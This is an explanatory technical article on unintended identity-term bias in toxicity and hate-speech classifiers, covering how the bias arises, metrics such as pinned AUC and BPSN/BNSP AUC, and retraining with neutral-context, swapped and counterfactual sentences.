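# Retraining text classifiers with synthetic neutral-context sentences to reduce bias

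## Why classifiers flag harmless sentences that mention a group

A toxicity classifier is a model that scores how likely a text is to be rude, hateful or otherwise unwanted. Publishers and social platforms use the scores to decide which comments to remove or send to a human moderator, and developers of language models use them to filter training text. The scores are often wrong when a text names a social group. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) reported in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* that early versions of a classifier built at Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, gave unreasonably high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". Developers try to correct this by retraining the classifier on harmless sentences that mention the same groups.

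Removing such texts mainly harms people writing about their own lives. *Demographics Should Not Be the Reason of Toxicity* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2020) found that classifiers trained on skewed data judged "She makes me happy to be gay" abusive. Removal also harms people who respond to abuse, since they often have to name its target. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) cites research finding that wrongful removal of posts about disability led users to censor themselves and withdraw from the platforms.

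### Scores, thresholds and errors

A toxicity classifier learns its rules from texts that people have labelled. For the Jigsaw classifier, human raters labelled 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's Talk pages, where editors discuss articles. A comment counted as toxic if it was rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make a reader leave the discussion. During training, the model computes a score for each comment, and the training procedure slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to bring the score closer to the human label. After many rounds, the model can score comments that no one has labelled. The model receives only texts and labels, not a definition of toxicity, so it can use any feature of the texts that helps predict the labels.

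The score usually runs from 0 to 1. A site picks a threshold, say 0.7, and treats any text that scores above it as toxic. A false positive is a harmless text that the classifier flags, and a false negative is a toxic one that it misses. Take 1,000 comments of which 96 are toxic, close to the proportion in Jigsaw's data. If the classifier flags 45 of the 904 harmless comments, its false positive rate is about 5%. If it misses 19 of the 96 toxic ones, its false negative rate is about 20%. Raising the threshold lowers the false positive rate and raises the false negative rate, without improving the model.

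Researchers often use the AUC to judge a model without choosing a threshold. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) defines it as the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 1.0 means that every toxic comment scores higher than every harmless one, and random scores would give 0.5.

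### How a frequent pairing becomes a rule

Dixon and colleagues drew up a list of 51 identity terms, words or phrases that name a social group, and counted how often each occurred in their data. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments but in only 0.5% of all comments. Those two figures, together with the share of comments that were toxic (about 9.6%), are enough to work out how often a comment containing the word was toxic:

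0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005 = 0.576

Out of 10,000 comments, about 960 would be toxic. About 50 would contain the word "gay", and about 29 of those would be toxic. So roughly 58% of the comments with the word are toxic, six times the rate for all comments. Zhang and colleagues later counted directly in all 159,686 comments of the dataset and found that 868 contain "gay", of which 57.4% are toxic.

The same calculation for other terms shows that the pattern is uneven. The results for rare words are rough because Dixon and colleagues rounded their percentages.

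| Term | Share of toxic comments containing it | Share of all comments containing it | Toxic share of comments with the term, calculated | Direct count by Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.5% | 58% | 57.4% |
| queer | 0.30% | 0.06% | 48% | – |
| homosexual | 0.8% | 0.2% | 38% | 34.4% |
| muslim | 0.2% | 0.1% | 19% | – |
| white | 0.9% | 0.7% | 12% | – |
| black | 0.7% | 0.6% | 11% | 13.1% |
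| atheist | 0.09% | 0.10% | 9% | – |

If a model could use only the presence of the word "gay" to score a comment, the score with the smallest average error would be the share of training comments containing the word that were labeled toxic, about 0.57. A model that also used the surrounding words could do better, and the Jigsaw models, which were neural networks, were able to learn from context. But the dataset held only about 370 harmless comments with the word. Dixon and colleagues explain that with so few, training produces too little error to force the model to distinguish harmless uses from toxic ones. Borkan and colleagues note more generally that, without constraints, machine learning systems tend to learn the simplest associations that predict the labels.

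Length made the problem worse, because toxic comments in the Wikipedia data tended to be short and the Jigsaw models were sensitive to length. This link between length and toxicity is an artefact, an accidental regularity in the data that a model uses in place of meaning. In "I am a gay man", the four words other than "gay" are too ordinary to lower the toxicity score, and the shortness of the sentence raises it.

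These errors barely affect an overall measure of quality such as AUC. The original Jigsaw model had an AUC of 0.96 on a test set of 31,866 ordinary comments. By the proportions above, that set would contain only about 70 harmless comments with the word "gay" among nearly 29,000 harmless ones. Even if all 70 had scored higher than every toxic comment, the AUC would have dropped by only about 0.002. To detect the errors, developers have to calculate error rates separately for each group.

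It is harder to say where the skew comes from. Borkan and colleagues name three possible sources: the make-up of the online population, labellers' prejudices, and how researchers choose texts to label. The choice of texts can badly distort a dataset. Hartmann and colleagues note that in one well-known collection of hateful tweets, a single author wrote 70% of the sexist tweets and a single author wrote 90% of the racist ones. The pairing also occurs outside Wikipedia. When they searched HateXplain, a dataset of short posts, for neutral names of marginalised groups, 85% of the sentences containing one were labelled "hate speech".

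If harmless uses of a word are too rare in the training data, developers can add some. Suppose the data already contain "Gay people are disgusting", labelled toxic. The developers add "The gay couple next door grow tomatoes", labelled harmless, and many more like it. These neutral-context examples put the word in harmless settings, so that it stops predicting the label and the model has to rely on the rest of the sentence. Reducing the toxic share of comments containing "gay" from 57.4% to the average of 9.6% would take about 4,300 more harmless comments, five times the number of comments in the dataset that contained the word. Dixon and colleagues took their neutral examples from Wikipedia articles. Developers can also produce them from templates (fixed sentences with a slot for the group's name) or have a language model write them.

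### Bias in the model, unfairness in its use

Dixon and colleagues distinguish unintended bias from unfairness, which people conflate when they talk about "biased algorithms". Every classifier has some bias that its makers want. A toxicity model, for example, should score toxic comments higher than harmless ones. Unintended bias is a difference in performance that the makers did not want, in this case between comments that contain different identity terms. It is a property of the model that researchers can measure on a test set. They use "unfairness" to mean a harm to people, which depends on how someone uses the scores.

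"Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification" describes a model that scores comments containing "gay" above the threshold whether or not they are toxic. If a site automatically removes everything above the threshold, people who want to use the word are at a disadvantage. If a site instead holds all comments for review and puts the highest scores first, moderators review and publish comments with "gay" sooner, and everyone else waits longer. A site that uses the same model but reviews comments in groups and publishes each group at once may treat no author unfairly.

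Retraining on better data can reduce a model's bias, but it does not show whether a site should remove comments without human review. Jigsaw advised against full automation, though human review is only a partial safeguard because moderators may simply follow the model's score.

### How common the failure is in deployed systems

Hartmann and colleagues ran the broadest test of commercial services, sending over five million queries to five of them between March and August 2024. On Civil Comments, a set of fairly long reader comments, the false positive rate was 3.3% for Jigsaw's Perspective API, 7.5% for Amazon Comprehend, 17.1% for OpenAI's moderation service, 20.4% for Microsoft's and 58.4% for Google's Natural Language API. Perspective's figure may understate its usual error rate, since Jigsaw also published that dataset. On HateXplain, a set of short posts, every service flagged more than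 40% of the harmless texts.

Group names cause only some of those errors. To find out how many, two of the researchers read 928 false positives along with estimates of each word's contribution to the score. Of the codes they assigned, the one for neutral sentences in which the group's name alone had raised the score made up 27% for Microsoft, 20% for Amazon, 18% for Google and 15% for OpenAI, but 6% for Perspective. Counter-speech, meaning replies that challenge hateful remarks, made up another 6% to 9%. The researchers also swapped words in otherwise identical sentences. Replacing a majority-group term with "gay" raised the score by 0.24 on average.

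In 2024, seven years after Jigsaw's researchers had described the problem, it was still common in competing products but had become much rarer in Jigsaw's own, Perspective. By 2019 Perspective offered a model that Jigsaw said was trained to mitigate this bias. That is consistent with the low figure, but an outside audit cannot show that the retraining was the cause. Perspective also often made the opposite error, missing 75.4% of the hateful sentences in ToxiGen, a partly machine-written set in which the hostility is mostly implicit.

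Perspective is still running as of early December 2026, but Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says the service will end on 31 December and offers users no direct help with moving to another one. Perspective handled 500 million requests a day at its peak, according to *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), a review of 241 papers that use or study the service. Its training data will remain in use through Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, which was trained on datasets that Jigsaw released for public competitions. Detoxify's documentation warns of bias towards vulnerable minorities.

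Many platforms are replacing such classifiers with large language models, which judge a text against a written policy. These models do far better on the simplest version of the problem. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) tested four current models in September 2026 on HateCheck, a public suite of short test sentences. For 421 of its templates, they compared seven versions that differed only in the group named. All four models had a balanced accuracy (the average of their success rates on hateful and on harmless sentences) above 0.95, and the differences between groups in how often they flagged harmless sentences largely disappeared once the wording was the same. The remaining differences were in how often models missed hateful statements. Hy4 Preview missed those about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same statements about other groups, and DeepSeek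 Flash missed them 4.4 points more often. Extra training sentences such as "I am a gay man" would therefore correct little in models like these.

Reclaimed slurs are insults that members of the target group use among themselves with pride or affection, so the word alone does not determine the correct label. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, gave eight language-model systems 300 posts, each containing one of three slurs and judged by at least five members of the community concerned. The systems' agreement with the majority of those judges ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, where 0 is agreement by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. WildGuard, a model built to screen conversations with chatbots, flagged every reclaimed use, but the test was somewhat unfair because it treated social-media posts as requests to a chatbot. Most of the other systems were also a generation or more behind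 those that Wang and Song tested, so the size of the gap between systems and judges may be out of date.

A language model can also over-flag when researchers use it to label data. In *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini relabel 7,838 machine-written texts that people had already judged. It called 748 harmless texts hateful and 270 hateful texts harmless. Its F1 score, which penalises both false alarms and misses, was 0.96 for texts about Christians and 0.76 for texts about Black people. The texts differed in more than the group they mentioned, so some of that gap may reflect harder material.

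The same caution applies to the filters that developers use to remove web text before training a language model, and to the "guardrail" models that screen a finished model's inputs and outputs. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) tested four filters and three guardrails on sentences from Common Crawl, a large web archive. Llama Guard, Meta's guardrail, flagged 38.1% of sentences that mentioned transgender people and 21.5% of those that mentioned cisgender people. For women and men, the figures were 30.1% and 19.4%. These rates are high because the comparison covered only sentences that at least one filter had already flagged. Web pages that mention different groups also differ in subject, which may explain part of the gaps. Two linguistics students read 500 of the sentences and would have kept 91.3% of those the guardrails flagged. However, they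 were deciding whether to remove text from a training corpus, and a reader can find a sentence offensive and still want to keep it.

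## Finding and measuring the failures

Before developers add neutral-context examples, they need to know which words their classifier wrongly reacts to, and in what kinds of sentence. They can draw up a first list from the training labels alone.

### Counting labels by term and length

Dixon and colleagues calculated the toxic share for each identity term at each comment length. The same count shows how many harmless comments a term needs. Suppose that n comments in one length band contain the term and h of them are harmful. To bring the harmful share down to a target p, such as the share among all comments of that length, developers have to add this many harmless comments:

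h / p − n

If 120 comments under 100 characters contain "lesbian" and 48 of them are harmful, reducing the harmful share to a target of 15% requires adding 48 / 0.15 − 120 = 200 neutral comments of that length. For comments over 1,000 characters that contain the word, it may require none. A single count over all lengths would hide this difference, and developers might then add sentences of the wrong length.

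Counting covers only the words on the list. Dixon and colleagues wrote theirs by hand and left finding terms automatically to later work. A word search also doesn't distinguish between different senses of "black" and "white", and it misses comments that refer to a group in other words. To find such comments, Borkan and colleagues had people mark which groups 450,000 comments referred to, which brought in phrases such as "same-sex marriage". Of the 10,997 comments marked as referring to gay or lesbian people, 28.4% were toxic, compared with 8.0% of all 1.8 million comments in the dataset.

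A skewed count is a reason to suspect bias, but the model may still have learned to use the rest of the sentence. Developers have to test the trained model to find out.

### Templates and swapped words

A template test puts many identity terms into the same sentences, so any difference in error rates between terms must come from the terms themselves. Dixon and colleagues built a set of 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic, from templates such as "I am a [group] person, ask me anything" and "I hate all [group]".

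Templates can also show which contexts cause errors. For *HateCheck*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) interviewed 21 employees of 16 organisations that work on online hate. Several worried that moderation systems flag people who quote abuse to object to it. The team used the interviews and earlier research to build 29 tests, 18 with hateful sentences and 11 with harmless ones that closely resemble them. Five people checked the label of every sentence, and the team dropped templates that produced doubtful cases.

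The version of Perspective tested in 2020 correctly classified 84.1% of neutral statements, such as "I live with two [group]", as non-hateful. It allowed only 15.6% of sentences that quoted hate in order to denounce it, and 3.8% of sentences that negated a hateful statement, such as "No [group] deserves to die". Those two contexts needed new data far more than plain statements did. Developers also have to measure both how often a classifier flags harmless text and how often it misses hate, because a filter can do well on one and badly on the other. SiftNinja, another commercial filter, allowed every neutral statement but caught only 7.9% of the sentences that openly expressed hatred of a group.

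Comparisons between groups can mislead if some groups have harder sentences. HateCheck includes reclaimed slurs for some groups only, and Wang and Song traced most of the apparent gaps in false positives to them. They therefore measured excess error only on the templates that all seven groups share:

excess error of group g = mean over templates of (error for g − mean error for the other six groups)

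An error counts as 1 and a correct decision as 0, and harmful and harmless templates are scored separately. To estimate the uncertainty, Wang and Song randomly resampled whole templates 2,000 times, which avoids treating seven versions of one sentence as seven independent tests.

Template sentences are short. HateCheck's average fewer than nine words, while the comments in Civil Comments average 48, according to Hartmann and colleagues. Developers can test more natural text by swapping words in real comments. Prabhakaran, Hutchinson and Mitchell (2019), in *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases*, did this with people's names, and the method works for group names too. They took 1,000 comments from each of four online sources, each with at most 50 words and a pronoun such as "he" or "she". They then replaced the pronoun with the names of controversial public figures,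 one at a time, and scored every version. The method needs no labels, because it measures only how far the score moves. If f(x) is the score of comment x and f(x, n) is its score with name n inserted, the four measures are:

- ScoreSens(n) = mean over x of [f(x, n) − f(x)], the average effect of one name
- ScoreDev = mean over x of the standard deviation of f(x, n) across names
- ScoreRange = mean over x of [highest f(x, n) − lowest f(x, n)]
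- LabelDist = mean over n of [1 − |A ∩ Bₙ| / |A ∪ Bₙ|], where A is the set of comments that the model flags in their original form and Bₙ the set that it flags with name n

For the toxicity model that Prabhakaran and colleagues tested, ScoreRange was only 0.10 to 0.12. Yet LabelDist was between 0.10 and 0.40, depending on the threshold, which means that of the comments the model flagged before or after a swap, it flagged 10% to 40% in only one version. Names also tended to change the score more in comments that had initially scored low.

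All swap tests assume that the swap should not change the score, which is sometimes false. "He is like Hitler" and "he is like Gandhi" deserve different scores. In *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (2018), Garg, Perot and colleagues give the pair "That's so gay" and "That's so straight", where only the first is a common insult. They expected fewer such pairs among harmless comments, so they reported results for harmless and toxic comments separately. Because swaps are more likely to make sense in short texts, they also limited the test to comments of at most ten tokens (roughly, words), so it doesn't measure how classifiers handle longer ones.

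### Input reduction

Templates and swaps test only the words that someone thought to include. Input reduction can find others, by deleting the parts of a text that the model does not need for its decision. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, measure how important each word is by removing it. If f(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to its prediction y for text x, then:

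importance of word i = f(y | x) − f(y | x without word i)

They delete the least important word, recalculate, and continue until the prediction changes.

OpenAI applied the method to the training data of its moderation model. Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, removed tokens greedily, meaning one at a time by whichever choice looked best at that step, until the score dropped below 0.8. One of the training sentences was "D3ath to all immigrants.", with a disguised spelling of "death". With invented scores, the reduction might run as follows:

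| Step | Text that remains | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Start | D3ath to all immigrants. | 0.97 |
| Remove "to" | D3ath all immigrants. | 0.97 |
| Remove "D3ath" | all immigrants. | 0.93 |
| Remove "all" | immigrants. | 0.71 |

The last deletion takes the score below 0.8, so "all immigrants." is the shortest text that keeps the score high, even without the threat.

OpenAI's models could classify the phrase "all immigrants." by itself as hateful. The phrase appeared in 21 training examples, 17 labeled "undesired" and 4 labeled "safe", which Markov and colleagues give as the possible cause. All 21 came from HateCheck, a suite designed for testing. Since 69% of HateCheck's sentences are hateful, a random 21 would include about 14 hateful ones, and other group names in the suite are likely to show a similar skew. Because OpenAI trained on these sentences, it could no longer use them as an independent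 test.

Over the whole training set, the reduction shortened the average sample from 722.3 characters to 15.9, about 2% of its original length. Markov and colleagues concluded that about 97% of the remaining key tokens were truly unsafe. They inferred this from other companies' classifiers and from keyword lists, not from human judgements of every token. That is a weak check for this fault, because another classifier may have learned the same false association, such as scoring "gay" as toxic, and would then confirm the error.

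The team reviewed the other 3% by hand. Irrelevant symbols such as the full stop had contributed to some scores. Some remainders were almost as long as the original text, a sign that the model may have memorised it. The model also handled disguised spellings badly. When one insult was written with spaces between the letters, only the last two letters remained.

The words left after reduction do not always reflect a rule that the model has learned. In one example from Feng and colleagues, a question-answering model gave the same answer with higher confidence when the question was reduced to the single word "did". Crowd workers showed almost no preference between reduced texts and randomly shortened ones. Feng and colleagues attribute these results to overconfidence, since no one had trained the models to be unsure about meaningless input. A sensible next step is to put the suspect phrase into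 several new harmless sentences and add training data only if those also score high.

### Searching by hand

OpenAI's staff also looked for weaknesses themselves before each release, a practice called red-teaming. They found that texts containing "#" received high hate scores, probably because many of the hateful training examples were short tweets. The model also gave high hate and violence scores to texts with words such as "black", even in "I hate black cats!" A test built only from neutral statements about people would not have revealed either problem.

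Developers can also read the false positives for one group at a time. Becker and colleagues did so in 2026 after a breakdown by group gave an odd result for texts about gay people. Perspective had correctly flagged 87 hateful texts in that group and wrongly flagged 508 harmless ones, including one that began "Gay people are awesome". The problem did not appear when they analyzed the original benchmark's results the same way, so a classifier that passes on one set of texts can still fail on another.

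### Error rates and pinned AUC

To judge later whether new data has helped, developers need figures that they can compare before and after retraining. Dixon and colleagues compared the false positive rate for each term t with the rate for the whole template set:

false positive equality difference = Σₜ |FPR − FPRₜ|

The same formula with false negative rates gives the false negative equality difference. A value of zero means only that all terms have the same rate, so a model that flags every harmless sentence would get zero for false positives. The sum does not show which term differs or whether its rate is too high or too low, and it grows with the number of terms, so results from different word lists are not comparable. It also depends on the threshold. Dixon and colleagues used the threshold at which the false positive and false negative rates on ordinary comments were equal, but a site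 may well choose another.

Group error rates on real comments have another weakness. Hartmann and colleagues point out that a group's error rates will be higher if the comments about it include more borderline cases, even if the model does not react to the group's name.

To avoid choosing a threshold, Dixon and colleagues also proposed pinned AUC. They mixed comments about the group with an equal number drawn from the whole dataset and calculated the AUC of the mixture:

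pinned AUC of group g = AUC(sample of texts about g + equally large sample of all texts)

Some of the same researchers later showed that pinned AUC depends on how many harmful and harmless texts the group has. In *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias*, Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) deleted half of the harmless sentences with "gay" from the template set, and the same model's pinned AUC for "gay" rose from 0.87 to 0.91.

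Pinned AUC is a weighted average of four comparisons between harmless and harmful texts, with each side drawn from either the group or the background (the rest of the data). Deleting harmless texts about the group gives less weight to the comparisons in which such texts score too high. Pinned AUC is therefore usable only if every group has the same mix of labels. Hartmann and colleagues still used it in 2025, but balanced their data for this reason.

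### Three separate AUCs

In *Nuanced Metrics*, Borkan and colleagues report three of these comparisons separately:

- subgroup AUC = P(a harmless text about the group scores below a harmful text about the group)
- BPSN AUC = P(a harmless text about the group scores below a harmful background text)
- BNSP AUC = P(a harmless background text scores below a harmful text about the group)

BPSN stands for "background positive, subgroup negative" and BNSP for "background negative, subgroup positive", where "positive" means harmful. A low BPSN AUC points to false positives for the group, and a low BNSP AUC points to false negatives. Each figure uses one set of harmless texts and one set of harmful texts, so changing the ratio of harmless to harmful texts does not distort it.

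An example with invented scores shows why one AUC per group is not enough:

| | Harmless texts | Harmful texts |
|---|---|---|
| About the group | 0.65, 0.72, 0.75 | 0.85, 0.90, 0.95 |
| Background | 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 | 0.60, 0.70, 0.80 |

Every comparison has 3 × 3 = 9 pairs. Within the group, each harmless text scores below each harmful one, so subgroup AUC is 9/9 = 1.0. For BPSN AUC, the group's harmless text at 0.65 scores below two of the harmful background texts, and those at 0.72 and 0.75 score below one each. Only 4 of the 9 pairs are in the right order, so BPSN AUC is 4/9 ≈ 0.44, worse than chance. BNSP AUC is 1.0.

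At a threshold of 0.5, a site would flag all the harmless texts about the group and none of the harmless background texts. Raising the threshold to 0.82 would let through all the harmless texts, but also every harmful background text. Pinned AUC would be the average of the four comparisons, 0.86, which makes the problem look mild.

BPSN and BNSP AUC have a blind spot of their own, because they register a shift in scores only when it puts texts in the wrong order. If the three harmless texts about the group had all scored 0.55, BPSN AUC would be 1.0, yet a site with a threshold of 0.5 would still flag them. Borkan and colleagues therefore add the average equality gap, which compares texts with the same label. For harmless texts it is:

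average equality gap = ½ − P(a harmless background text scores above a harmless text about the group)

It runs from −0.5 to 0.5, and zero means no overall shift. In the example it is 0.5. It does not measure whether the shift would change any decision, and it can miss a group whose scores have the same average as the background but are more spread out.

### Measures for swapped texts

For texts that differ only in the group named, Garg and colleagues use the counterfactual token fairness gap, the average change in score:

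CTF gap = mean over texts x of [mean over swapped versions x′ of |f(x) − f(x′)|]

The gap measures how consistently a model scores paired sentences, so it can be zero even when both scores are wrong. For example, one model that replaced the listed group names with a single placeholder scored both "Some people are gay" and "Some people are straight" at 0.61. The gap for that pair is zero, but a threshold of 0.5 would flag both sentences.

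Sturman, Joshi and colleagues (2024), in *Debiasing Text Safety Classifiers through a Fairness-Aware Ensemble*, compare whole sets of versions, such as one question about restaurants asked for several cuisines:

average counterfactual variance = mean over sets of Var(scores within the set)

This measure is also zero if a model is equally wrong about every group, and it does not show which group has the higher scores. Its size depends on the number of groups. Scores of 0.7 and 0.1 have a variance of 0.09, but one score of 0.7 and six of 0.1 have a variance of only 0.044. Sturman and colleagues consider the measure better suited to comparing models than to judging one alone. To find the affected group, they use sliced averages, which are each group's mean scores, calculated separately for safe and unsafe texts.

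### What to record before adding data

Developers should finalize the test texts before they add any training data, keep those texts out of the training set, and record the model version and threshold. For each group, they need the false positive and false negative rates, the three AUCs, and the number of harmless and harmful texts used to calculate them. TensorFlow's *Applying MinDiff to Improve Model Fairness* (2020) warns that groups with few examples have wide confidence intervals, which make it hard to tell whether a difference is real. If a classifier flags 3 of 30 harmless texts, its false positive rate is 10%, but the 95% interval runs from about 4% to 26%, compared with 9% to 11% if it flags 300 of 3,000.

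All these figures should be split by text length, because an improvement confined to short texts can otherwise look like a general one. Borkan and colleagues reported separate results for comments under 100 characters, because Jigsaw had added most of its new data at short lengths. They compared these with results for all comments, which include the short ones, so the comparison does not isolate long comments. Bands that do not overlap, such as under 100, 100 to 500 and over 500 characters, avoid this problem.

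Two models trained on the same data differ by chance. Dixon and colleagues trained each of their models ten times to show how much the results varied. Developers need to measure this variation in the unchanged model before they can attribute a small improvement to new data. They should also leave some identity terms out of the added data to test whether a correction carries over to terms it did not cover. Garg and colleagues held out 12 of their 47 single-word terms for this purpose.

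## Choosing what the paired sentences should change

Once developers know which words cause errors and in which contexts, they must decide what a new training sentence should share with the existing ones. For example, the training data might contain "Immigrants are selfish", labelled hateful. The table shows three designs that start from this sentence.

| Design | New sentence | Label | What stays the same | False rule it should break |
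|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral-context example | Immigrants run two bakeries on our street. | harmless | the group's name | Any text about immigrants is hateful. |
| Group swap | Muslims are selfish. | hateful | everything except the group's name | The same insult counts for one group but not for another. |
| Label-flipping edit | Immigrants are generous. | harmless | everything except the words that made the text hateful | Words or style found in both versions decide the label. |

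### Three edits to one sentence

A neutral-context example differs so much from the original sentence that it does not show the classifier which words made the original hateful, even if developers match the two texts by length. The added sentences may also share a style. If they all come from encyclopaedia articles, a classifier can learn that "gay" is harmless in encyclopaedic prose and still flag it in casual comments.

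A group swap changes only the group's name. Park, Shin and Fung used this method in *Reducing Gender Bias in Abusive Language Detection* (2018) on about 18,000 tweets, a third of them labelled sexist. Classifiers trained on such data flagged "You are a good woman" as sexist. The researchers swapped male and female terms in copies of the training tweets and added these copies to the training data, which removes the link between gender and label.

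Swapping words can make a classifier treat two groups equally but still be wrong about both. Suppose that 10% of a dataset is harmful, including 60 of its 100 texts with "woman" and 10 of its 100 texts with "man". After a swapped copy of each text is added, each word appears in 200 texts, of which 70, or 35%, are harmful. That is more than three times the original overall rate. Similarly, in one of Park and colleagues' models, swapping cut the false positive equality difference between male and female terms from 0.254 to 0.040 but raised the AUC on template sentences only from 0.633 to 0.657. Part of that low AUC may come from the test, which counted any insult as abusive, while the model had learned from sexist tweets. Garg and colleagues saw the same pattern in the scores of individual sentences. When they added swapped comments to their training data, the toxicity score of "Some people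 are gay" fell from 0.98 to 0.82 and that of "Some people are straight" rose from 0.02 to 0.11.

Swapping the group named in hateful text can also correct missed abuse, which is the larger remaining problem in some current models. Wang and Song found that Hy4 Preview classified "I really can't stand trans people like you" as hate speech but did not flag the same sentence about women, which it explained as "personal dislike toward a specific individual". The model missed 30 hateful templates when they were about women, and in 22 of these its explanation differed in this way from those it gave for other groups.

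Changing one word is not always enough. Garg and colleagues give the pair "Christians go to church" and "Jews go to temple", where two words have to change together. Sturman and colleagues had a language model rewrite whole sentences while keeping their intent and meaning the same. One example in their prompt turns a threat against a boy into a threat against a girl and changes "him" to "her".

A label-flipping edit changes a text only as much as needed to reverse its correct label. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, had crowd workers edit film reviews so that the opposite label applied, while keeping the reviews coherent and avoiding unnecessary changes. If the training data contain both versions, every word they share appears once with each label, so it doesn't predict the label within that pair. A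 film's genre, for instance, stopped predicting whether the review was positive. A neural network trained on the original reviews correctly classified 79.3% of original reviews but only 55.7% of edited ones. After training on both kinds, it reached 81.7% and 92.0%.

The smallest edit is harder to identify in long texts. When two workers edited the same review, the positions they changed overlapped by 41.6% for reviews of up to 50 tokens and by 16.2% for reviews of more than 300.

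For hate speech, trained annotators wrote about 15,000 such edits for *Learning from the Worst* (Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues, 2020). They often reversed the sentiment, negated the attack, or quoted it in order to comment on it. They also replaced the target, for example changing "black people" to "the local council". Reversing the sentiment leaves the group's name in both versions, so the name cannot explain the change of label. Replacing the target leaves the name only in the hateful version, which makes the name a better predictor of hate than before. In *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias*, Sen, Samory and colleagues (2022) therefore treated edits to identity words as a separate type, and found that these edits can raise false positives.

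### OpenAI's contrast template

Earlier versions of OpenAI's moderation model classified the phrase "black women." as hateful with high confidence. To correct such errors, Markov and colleagues filled in templates that tended to produce hateful predictions, such as "[subject] is selfish". They labeled the sentence hateful if the subject was a group such as "Latino" and safe if it was a random object such as "black blanket".

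Markov and colleagues believe that this contrast pushes the model to learn the right features. A negative description or the name of a group is not enough on its own to make a text hateful, but the two together might be. The model got better at detecting hate after OpenAI added the synthetic data, but that does not show that it learned this rule.

A simple additive model makes the logic easier to check. It starts from a fixed bias b, adds a weight g if the text names a group and a weight i if it contains an insult, and flags the text if the total is above zero:

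score = b + g × (1 if a group is named, otherwise 0) + i × (1 if an insult is present, otherwise 0)

Suppose every hateful text in the training data contains both the group's name and an insult, and the other texts contain neither. The classifier can fit these data perfectly using the group's weight alone (b = −1, g = +2, i = 0) or the insult's weight alone, and the labels give no reason to prefer either solution. In real data, though, the group's name is the same word each time while the insults vary, so the name is often the easier pattern to learn.

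The table compares these weights with a set that handles all four combinations correctly.

| Text | Group | Insult | Correct label | Score with b = −1, g = +2, i = 0 | Score with b = −3, g = +2, i = +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bakery opens at six. | no | no | harmless | −1 | −3 |
| Immigrants run the bakery. | yes | no | harmless | +1 (wrong) | −1 |
| The blanket is selfish. | no | yes | harmless | −1 | −1 |
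| Immigrants are selfish. | yes | yes | hateful | +1 | +1 |

With both harmless cases in the training data, the weights have to satisfy three conditions:

- b + g < 0, so that a group alone is harmless
- b + i < 0, so that an insult alone is harmless
- b + g + i > 0, so that the combination is hateful

A bias of −3 and two weights of +2 meet all three, and only the combination gets a positive score.

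OpenAI's template supplies two of the four combinations, an insult with a group and an insult with an object. The faulty weights in the table already classify both correctly, so in this model the template would not correct the original error, and "Immigrants run the bakery" would still score +1. The template lacks a group without an insult, which a neutral-context example provides. OpenAI's labelling scheme has a category for neutral statements about group identity, so such sentences may have entered the training data in another way. Markov and colleagues reported that their finished model could still give higher hate scores to texts containing "gay". They attributed this to social bias in data from the internet and said that balanced template data had not fully removed the problem.

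The template does counter a narrower rule, that "black" near an insult makes a sentence unsafe, because it produces safe sentences that call a black blanket selfish. But people don't normally call blankets selfish, and a classifier might learn to pass only such odd sentences. Röttger and colleagues use more natural contrasts in HateCheck, such as "I really can't stand cauliflower." Vidgen and colleagues banned templates partway through their project because the model could too easily classify many copies of a sentence that differed only in the group named.

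The additive model can misclassify harmless phrases that name two groups. If "black" and "women" each have a weight of +2, "black women" scores −3 + 2 + 2 = +1. A neural network can avoid this by learning the combination of a group and an insult, for example with a bias of −1 and a weight of +2 that applies only when both occur together. To push the network towards that solution, developers should include harmless sentences that name two groups.

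In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) argue that in tasks that require understanding language, no single word should help predict the label, because meaning depends on how words combine. With two equally common labels, each should have a probability of 0.5 whichever word the text contains. This principle is stricter than most developers need. Gardner and colleagues accept that "amazing" helps predict a positive film review, and that using it makes sense if accuracy on such reviews is the only goal.

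Their analysis also explains why collecting more data in the same way does not help. Suppose the labels would be balanced for a word, but the collection process rejects harmless texts containing it with probability r. The harmful share of the texts with that word then approaches:

1 / (2 − r)

If r is 0.5, the share is two-thirds, however large the dataset becomes. Developers have to add the missing combinations deliberately.

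### How the policy changes the labels

The label for an insult that doesn't target a protected group depends on what the classifier is supposed to detect. HateCheck defines hate speech as abuse of a protected group, or of people because they belong to one, so it labels "You make me sick" and "Artists are parasites to our society" non-hateful. A toxicity classifier meant to detect rude or disrespectful comments should probably flag both.

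Under a toxicity policy, an insult aimed at a person is enough to count as toxic, so the second condition becomes b + i > 0. A bias of −1, a group weight of 0 and an insult weight of +2 satisfy the conditions, and the group's name has no influence on the score. Under a hate policy, an insult alone must score below zero and an insult with a group must score above zero, so in the additive model g must be positive. Naming a group will therefore always raise the score, and developers can only ensure that the name alone does not push the score past the threshold.

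The policy also limits how far developers can balance the data. Dixon and colleagues could aim to make the toxic share of comments containing each term match the share in the whole dataset, because a comment can be rude without naming a group. But if every hateful text names a listed group and no text names more than one, texts that name no group lower the overall hateful share but not the share for any term. The terms then cannot all match the overall share.

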